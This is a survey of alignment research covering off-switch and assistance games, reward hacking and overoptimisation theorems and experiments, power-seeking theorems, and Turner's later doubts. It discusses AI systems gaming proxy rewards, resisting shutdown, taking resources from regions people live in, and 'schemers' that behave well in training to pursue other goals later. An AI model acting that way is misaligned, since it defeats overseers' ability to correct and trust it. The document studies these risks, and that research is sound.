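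Stuart Russell presented the off-switch theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI" in a 2019 book, and it has been prominent in arguments about alignment since. It has had much less effect on how developers train AI systems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes assistance games as a still poorly studied way to train assistants. One reason is that, unlike RLHF, they need a model of how people respond to what the assistant does. *AssistanceZero* addresses this in Minecraft, a building game, where the assistant helps a person build something without being told what it is.

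Theoretical work in 2026 has made the framework more practical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why an assistant should treat people as partners who know that it is watching. Suppose Ann wants either tea, which requires a mug, or water, which she can drink from a mug or a glass. An assistant thinks these are equally likely and assumes she picks at random among suitable cups. If she takes a mug, the assistant can be only two-thirds sure that she wants tea. But if Ann knows the assistant is watching, she will take a glass when she wants water, to avoid confusion. An assistant that expects this can be sure she wants tea when she takes a mug.

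Others have stopped relying on uncertainty to make machines defer. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people ranked above its task, and proves that it will then accept shutdown in a single round of Garber and colleagues' version of the game. Like Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, this result requires the designer to build in the property that the proof needs. Giving a language model five goals in a fixed order is much harder than adding a formula to a reward, and anyone applying the proof to such a model would have to show that training had produced those goals in that order.

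## When optimising a proxy reward goes wrong: theorems and measurements, 2020 to 2026

Designers rarely have a reward function that captures everything they want, so they usually train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in. For example, a video site that wants people to be glad they watched might use watch time. According to an adage called Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Since 2020 researchers have proved theorems about when this happens to proxy rewards, and measured how often it happens and how much harm it does.

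### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another.

The paper's example is a website whose owner cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The website's true value is the sum of its scores on these four measures, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below zero.

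| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase revenue.

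This isn't always bad. If a unit of revenue were worth two units of diversity and always required giving up only one, the owner would want to give up all the diversity. A second theorem identifies when it is bad. Roughly, if each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the others, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

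The example also suggests a remedy. Revenue and engagement were scarce at the start, so it made sense to reward them, and the mistake was to keep rewarding them after all four scores had reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a person who keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most can guarantee improvement if the robot works slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. But the person has to know what matters most, which is difficult if the owner left out well-being because nobody could measure it.

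### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of agent policies, if the functions rank at least one pair of those policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the owner prefers the opposite. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan with a higher proxy reward than another then cleans at least one more of those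 two rooms, so the owner values it at least as highly, even if only the other plan includes the kitchen.

This changes if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, it earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, it earns 0.4 from the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner. The second proxy is therefore hackable too.

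Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is nearly unavoidable. If the agent can follow any agent policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is the reward for each action multiplied by how often the agent takes it, added up over all situations. If neither condition holds, some small change in these frequencies raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

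Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because these policies can still be adjusted slightly. A finite set of policies may not allow such adjustments, and Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists for any finite set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed, which excludes a few unusual sets. It also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of their environment. For these agents, even a finite set of policies may have no safe imperfect model. Training can adjust the probabilities with which language models choose words, so the impossibility result is more relevant to them than the finite-set result.

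The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a harmful trade exists, but not that training will find it. To conclude that training on a hackable proxy will go wrong is therefore to overread the theorem. Suppose the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the kitchen. But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants.

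Skalse and colleagues are inconsistent about what hackability implies. They write that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but also that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The second statement doesn't follow from their theorem.

### How often training goes wrong

Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues ran a much larger test in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees. They generated true rewards and proxies at random and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. Nearly all the pairs of true reward and proxy must have been hackable, so this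 is good evidence that hackable proxies often do no harm. But the figure depends on the environments and rewards they chose, and it isn't an estimate for commercial AI systems.

Their explanation of the drops is geometric. A traveller who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east will make progress at first. If they then reach a wall that runs east-south-east, and follow it in whichever direction is closer to north-east, they will drift south. The compass stands for the proxy, and the walls stand for limits on behaviour, such as an agent being unable to take an action more than 100% of the time.

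This led to a method for stopping early. If the compass is wrong by at most 45 degrees, the traveller should stop when the wall forces them more than 45 degrees away from its direction, because they could then be moving away from their goal. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the equivalent rule for agents prevents any drop in true reward. In their experiments the rule prevented every drop, but agents also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most runs had no drop to prevent, so the rule makes sense mainly where a drop would be very harmful. The designer must also set an upper limit on how wrong the proxy is, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

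### Overoptimisation in language models

Measuring such drops in language models would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised answers against the proxies and recorded the scores the gold model gave them.

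They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved the answers from the original model's by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of all answers stay the same and grows as they change. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score, R, was close to

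- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gain rises, peaks and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from, and would be down to about 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

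Larger proxies and more data gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

The gold model was itself a sometimes poor proxy for human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and an answer about potholes damaging vehicles at 0.55. The experiment therefore measured only the errors that a proxy adds to its labels, not the errors in the labels themselves.

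Theory only partly explains the fall. Gao and colleagues proved that if true scores are normally distributed and the proxy's errors are independent normal noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores never lowers the expected true score, so something other than such noise must have caused the fall. They suspect that proxies learn patterns that hold only for ordinary answers, such as that longer answers are better. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes, and the curves have a similar shape. But Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying out different curves, so the agreement is only qualitative.

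Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula and then tested it. They assumed the true scores of possible answers were independent draws from a normal distribution and asked how much M comparisons can help pick a good one. They proved that the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has changed. If K isn't the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons should raise the gain by only about 40%. Changing the model further without more data doesn't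 raise this limit, so they recommend letting K grow in line with log M.

They tested how the gain depends on data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm. The experiments didn't use human preferences or train a language model on the proxy.

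The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its proof uses the best estimate of each answer's true score that the data allow, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected true score. Real proxies are less accurate than this, and the fall that Gao and colleagues measured depends on the kinds of errors those proxies make.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

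Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a KL-divergence penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original, where the proxy is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer with a proxy reward of 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising that frequency to once in a thousand adds 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.013. If the model gives another bad answer, with a reward of a million, once in 10^18 times, raising that frequency to once in a million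 also adds 1, with a divergence of only about 0.00003. With heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward this way with almost no divergence, while its answers are on average no better than the original model's.

If errors are light-tailed, extreme ones are too rare for this to work. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed on the whole. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but outputting the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13.

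This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because whatever makes a proxy overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. If so, the theorem about light-tailed errors doesn't apply to RLHF, even though the errors do seem to be light-tailed. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors shows only that bad agent policies with high rewards exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty probably wouldn't produce them, though they are more worried about set-ups that cap the divergence. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tails, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore very large gains and losses.

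*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a narrower definition of hackable. It requires a proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under an original, or "base", agent policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it can give a lower true reward than the base policy gets. A proxy that rewards a cleaning robot equally for rooms of unequal value wouldn't be hackable, because the robot still ends up cleaning all of them.

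They then proved a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation, both gains are in standard deviations under the base agent policy, and χ² measures how much the agent's situations and actions differ from the base agent policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.8. The true gain is then at least 0.75 if χ² is 4, but the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.75 if χ² is 16. The right-hand side is zero for the base agent policy, so an agent that maximises the right-hand side can't do worse than the base.

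Laidlaw and colleagues turned this bound into a training method that penalises χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence between actions. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent saved money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

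| Task | Base | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The penalty based on the theory beat the usual one in all four tasks. But these figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. The tasks were also known cases of reward hacking, so they don't show how common reward hacking is.

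Other proofs have used the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses it to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, its repaired proxies are no longer hackable.

For chatbots, the advantage over the KL penalty was small, and the ranges of the two results overlapped. The theory doesn't predict a large advantage there, because RLHF usually treats a whole answer as a single action, so small changes can't build up over later steps. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice of penalty to matter more as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations.

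## The power-seeking theorems of 2019 to 2023

An AI system with the wrong goal is more dangerous if it also resists correction. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some means would help an agent achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine that makes paperclips would have a reason to keep itself running if it predicted that this would lead to more paperclips, even if it didn't value its own survival. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because someone can have good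 reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

These arguments were informal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalize part of the thesis. Most later theorems on the subject build on their model.

### Power as average achievable value

Suppose a robot at a door can either shut down permanently or enter a hall, which leads to a garden. It can stay in the hall or the garden indefinitely, but it can never go back.

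Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a given reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best agent policy earns starting from state s. They average this over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the totals would grow without limit as the discount factor γ approached 1.

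Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Being off then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. From the hall, the robot can settle in the hall or the garden, whichever has the higher reward, so the hall's power is the average of the larger of two such numbers, which is 2/3. A state from which the robot could step directly into any of n places and stay there would have a power of n/(n + 1).

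The garden also has a power of only 1/2. A robot that can never leave the garden is still running, but it has no more control over its future than a robot that is off. Power in this sense means having choices, and survival matters only because a robot that has shut down has none. The model contains no people, so this isn't power over them. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

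### Rearranging the rewards

These figures depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the only reward was for being off, being off would have the most power. Turner and colleagues get a result that doesn't depend on one distribution by taking a given set of rewards and rearranging them among the states.

Suppose the three places where the robot could end up have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. The door's own reward doesn't affect the choice. We assume for now that the robot cares a lot about the future.

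| Off | Hall | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Shutting down is best in two cases and staying on in four. We could have predicted this without the table. When being off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with either the hall's or the garden's makes staying on best. Each arrangement that favours shutting down therefore gives two that favour staying on, and these are all different.

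A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that we can make by rearranging it. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as its opposite does. They define "most" the same way for distributions over reward functions, which can represent our beliefs about the agent's reward.

This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. If γ is below 0.5, the robot discounts later rewards so heavily that it also prefers to shut down in the fifth row of the table, where it can reach the garden only after a step in the hall. The count is then three to three, and the theorem still holds. The definition also counts every arrangement equally. Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others, so a result that holds for two thirds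 of the arrangements need not have a probability of two thirds.

### More options, more power

In these theorems, an option is a record of how often the agent will visit each state if it follows a particular agent policy, with later visits discounted. One state's options contain a copy of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns each of the other state's options into one of the first state's. For example, the robot's only option from the off state is to stay off for ever. Swapping the labels "off" and "hall" turns this into staying in the hall for ever, which the robot can do from the hall. From the hall, it can also go to the garden.

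Turner and colleagues proved two main results:

- If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the state with more options has at least as much power for most distributions of rewards.
- If the options after one action contain a copy of those after another, then keeping more options open is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided that the agent can't reach the same states by some third action.

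Both results hold for any discount factor, but they need what the paper calls "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". Suppose the robot has to leave the hall for one of two gardens. If it shuts down, it is in a single state from the first step onwards. If it stays on, it spends one step in the hall and the rest in a garden. No relabelling can make these two paths match, so the second result doesn't apply.

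Turner and colleagues covered more cases with another theorem, about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, so the step in the hall makes no difference. If such an agent can choose among several states in which it could stay for ever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. This applies to a given spot on the floor as much as to being off, but the robot can cross the spot and leave again, whereas it can avoid ending up off only by never shutting down. In one of their examples, Pac-Man dies at once if he goes left, which leads to a single "game over" screen, while going right leaves thousands of possible endings open.

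### When seeking power is a detour

The theorems don't imply that an agent's best policy always seeks power. For example, a driver on a one-way street might have four places to stop and be able to stay at any of them forever. Waiting at the first place preserves the most power because it keeps all four available. But in three quarters of the possible rankings of the four places, the best one is further along, and a patient driver will give up some power to reach it.

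Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats this proof to show that the definitions alone do not make optimal policies seek power. Power depends on how well the agent does on average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it a lot without making the action that leads there best for most reward functions.

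### What the theorems assume

Anyone applying these theorems to a real system has to show that it comes close to meeting these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- Rewards depend only on the state.
- The options that one choice leaves open contain a copy of those that the other leaves open.
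- For the results about where two actions lead, the outcomes available after each action are separate.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks an agent can't observe everything, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold anyway, but they didn't prove this.

Randomness is a serious problem for the theorems because it can break the symmetry they require. Suppose one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. If Pac-Man dies now, the final screen is certain, but if he survives, he can't be sure of reaching any particular final screen, because it also shows where the ghost happens to be. Swapping labels can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one. Critics of the paper argued that this excludes most environments with random events. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make the symmetry condition hard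 to satisfy.

When the theorem doesn't apply, its conclusion may be true or false. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot that stays on will end up in the hall or the garden, and the three rewards are 10, 9 and 0. If being off is worth 10, staying on is worth 4.5 on average. If being off is worth 9, staying on is worth 5. The robot should stay on only when being off is worth 0. Shutting down is therefore best in four of the six arrangements, because a robot that stays on can't choose the better room.

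Critics also pointed out that reversible actions limit what the theorems can predict. If a robot can walk into a small room and come out again, going in doesn't rule anything out. The theorem may then imply that the robot will probably end up in the larger room next door, but not which room it will enter first. Shutdown is the clearest case of an action that does rule out the alternatives, because a robot that is off can't then choose something else.

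Working out what the paper proves takes effort, because the main text has 22 definitions, many of which depend on earlier ones. A reader who knows only the title could easily think it proves more than it does. Turner and colleagues warn that "our results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". But they also write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", which is a claim about how the results apply to the real world. They also conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but proving this would require a model that includes other agents.

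### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the swapping argument works even if the robot doesn't choose well. The robot's choice only has to change when we rearrange its rewards in the right way, a property they call retargetability.

Suppose a decision-making procedure takes some input, such as a reward function, and leads to either A or B. If every input that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of these rearrangements are the same, then at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A. In the table above, A is shutting down, B is staying on, and n is 2.

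Turner and Tadepalli proved that any procedure is retargetable if it depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. This covers many agents that aren't optimal. For example, a robot that always picked the outcome with the lowest reward would also stay on in four of the six cases. The generalisation removes an unrealistic assumption, but it also shows that the result has little to do with intelligence. The robot tends to stay on because more outcomes leave it on than off, and even if it picked one of the three outcomes at random, it would stay on two thirds of the time.

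Picking an outcome at random is different from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent has to be competent to reach most outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must get past deadly traps to collect treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms could find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If keys are worth more than swords, it may stay in the first room, but if the values are swapped so that swords are worth more, it will leave to get the sword.

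In "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022), Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and they speculate that advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power for most reward functions. The inference seems reasonable, since we want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. The speculation also depends on the assumption that changing the reward in training changes the agent's goals in a corresponding way. A footnote cites Turner's argument that trained agents don't necessarily try to maximise their reward. That argument later led Turner to reassess these theorems.

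The theorem also doesn't apply to a procedure that makes the same choice whatever its input. Some of the cases it does cover are no cause for concern. Turner and Tadepalli point out, for example, that we would want a mapmaking robot with good goals to keep itself running.

### Trained agents in new situations

Training rules out many goals, so the share of all possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown may not be very informative about a trained agent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar therefore counted only the goals that training leaves open, which they call the training-compatible goal set. This set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

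Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fit two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and that in training it never visited any of the states it can now reach, including the shutdown state. The rewards for these states made no difference in training, so we can rearrange them and get another goal that fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but can keep returning to n other states. If γ is high enough, shutting down can be best only if its reward is higher than the reward for each of those n states. Swapping its reward with that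 of any one of them then gives a goal under which the agent should carry on. Goals that favour avoiding shutdown therefore outnumber goals that favour shutting down by at least n to one. If n is 99, at least 99% of the goals that favour one or the other favour avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. They list this assumption among those they would like future work to test. Every counting argument needs a premise like this, but the training method's inductive bias makes it doubtful here.

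The theorem also assumes that rewards can't be negative, so the agent never has a reason to shut down just to avoid further losses. If every step brought a negative reward and shutting down brought zero reward, the agent should shut down as soon as it could. The shutdown state must also be new to the agent. If developers had trained it to shut down on request, rearranging the reward for that state could produce a goal inconsistent with the training, and the proof would fail. The theorem is therefore most relevant to an agent that has never practised shutting down and is in a completely unfamiliar situation.

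### Resources without counting

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which predates all of this work, models a universe of separate regions instead of counting reward functions. The agent adds up how much it values the state of each region, and it can use resources from one region to act in another.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one of the regions, which might be where people live. Suppose it can also extract resources there without any lasting loss, and these would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

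In their toy example, the agent wants to change zeros to ones in the regions it values. Each change uses a unit of energy, and the agent can get a unit by permanently destroying a zero or a one anywhere. If it is indifferent to a region, and there are at least as many zeros elsewhere as digits in that region, it will destroy all of the region's digits or all but one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. Their model is still useful for answering the claim that a powerful AI would leave us alone because there are more resources in space. An agent that took resources from the asteroids could take ours as well, unless doing so would use up more resources than it gained.

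The conclusion covers every optimal strategy, so it doesn't depend on how training picks a goal. But it assumes that the agent can work out the best strategy and is indifferent, or nearly so, to what happens to the region. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which is about a wide range of both. Turner and colleagues assume much less about goals than Benson-Tilsen and Soares do, but they need symmetries in the environment. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that their rearrangements of an agent's goal reveal little about what the agent will do with the goal it has.

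## The dispute over what the power-seeking theorems show, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Alex Turner finished a doctoral thesis on the power-seeking theorems. In the abstract, he argued that an AI agent's goals would usually clash with human ones, and that the agent would therefore "very probably resist correction" (Turner 2022). This went further than the papers had, because it assumes that a real AI system's goal is something like a random draw from the arrangements of rewards that the theorems compare, and that the system pursues that goal competently. By March 2024 Turner no longer believed this, and in a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he listed two of his own papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

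### How people used the theorems

Turner had connected the theorems with AI risk early on. In a short talk under the username TurnTrout, he described many alignment failures, such as escaping confinement and refusing a shutdown, as cases of power-seeking. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he drew on the theorems to argue that developers shouldn't build advanced AI to maximise an objective at all.

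The clearest evidence that the theorems had influence comes from Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-authored the 2023 theorem about trained agents. When Turner wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much sooner, she replied that the work had helped convince machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. She had often sent colleagues the 2021 paper, because a formal paper from a leading conference was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's essay. So the theorems did change some conversations, though perhaps partly because of where they appeared. A critic who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper advised against using it to persuade people in this way, in case they took it for a formal proof of a central argument about AI risk. Turner answered that this advice had suited an earlier version, and that the new one had enough caveats.

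Influence on policy is much harder to find. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Thorstad lists it among the policy reports that defend concern about existential risk. But Turner complained that the draft left out his formal results, so Carlsmith had evidently built the argument without them. Carlsmith replied that they seemed helpful and relevant. He expected AI systems to seek power because power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", which doesn't require a theorem.

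Thorstad also mentions British prime minister Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. These are examples of political concern about existential risk in general. Turner complains in a 2024 essay that some people lobbying in Washington were relying on unsound arguments. Neither Thorstad nor Turner identifies a law or regulation that depended on the theorems, and politicians had other reasons for concern, including public warnings from well-known AI researchers.

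### Turner's change of mind

Turner began his reassessment with *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he argued that researchers, himself included, had confused the reward used in training with the trained agent's goal.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it has just done. The robot may work out that the button strengthens its habits. But those habits are finding rubbish and putting it in bins, so it has no obvious reason to press the button itself.

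Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that they assume far more exploration than any real agent carries out. If people learned this way, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up travelling across the world to get it. A real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Training also reinforces the pursuit of whatever accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, training an agent to reach the goal is identical to training it to reach red objects.

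The 2021 paper is about agents that follow an optimal policy for their reward function. If a trained robot's goal isn't its reward, counting reward functions is not a way to count the goals it might have. Turner later judged that treating the two as the same was a serious mistake in the 2021 paper and a lesser one in the 2022 sequel, because the sequel also covers learned behaviour that isn't optimal.

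The case for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on AI systems wanting reward, and Turner's 2022 essay relies on that case. Turner argues that a robot that wants rubbish put away will avoid pressing its own reward button, because pressing it would change what the robot wants and lead it to put less rubbish away. In a footnote, his collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values.

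In the harsher 2024 essay, Turner writes that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" because of the mistaken idea about reward. He gave up the claim that real AI systems resemble the agents in the theorems closely enough for the theorems to apply. He didn't withdraw any of the proofs, since nobody had found a relevant mathematical mistake.

Turner's new optimism also had limits. The essay is about language models trained to predict text and then adjusted with a little RLHF, and it excludes training intended to produce autonomous agents. A commenter asked what would happen if an AI were rewarded for results over a very long period of training, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this would be more dangerous: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that carry out long tasks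 as agents, so the essay's reassurance applies to less of what they do than it did in 2024.

### What to count

The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of the argument. A superintelligent AI's goals will lie somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of that space is compatible with our survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training selects goals from that fraction, we should expect the AI's goals to fall outside it.

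Carlsmith had made a similar argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because nearly any goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and Carlsmith inferred that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

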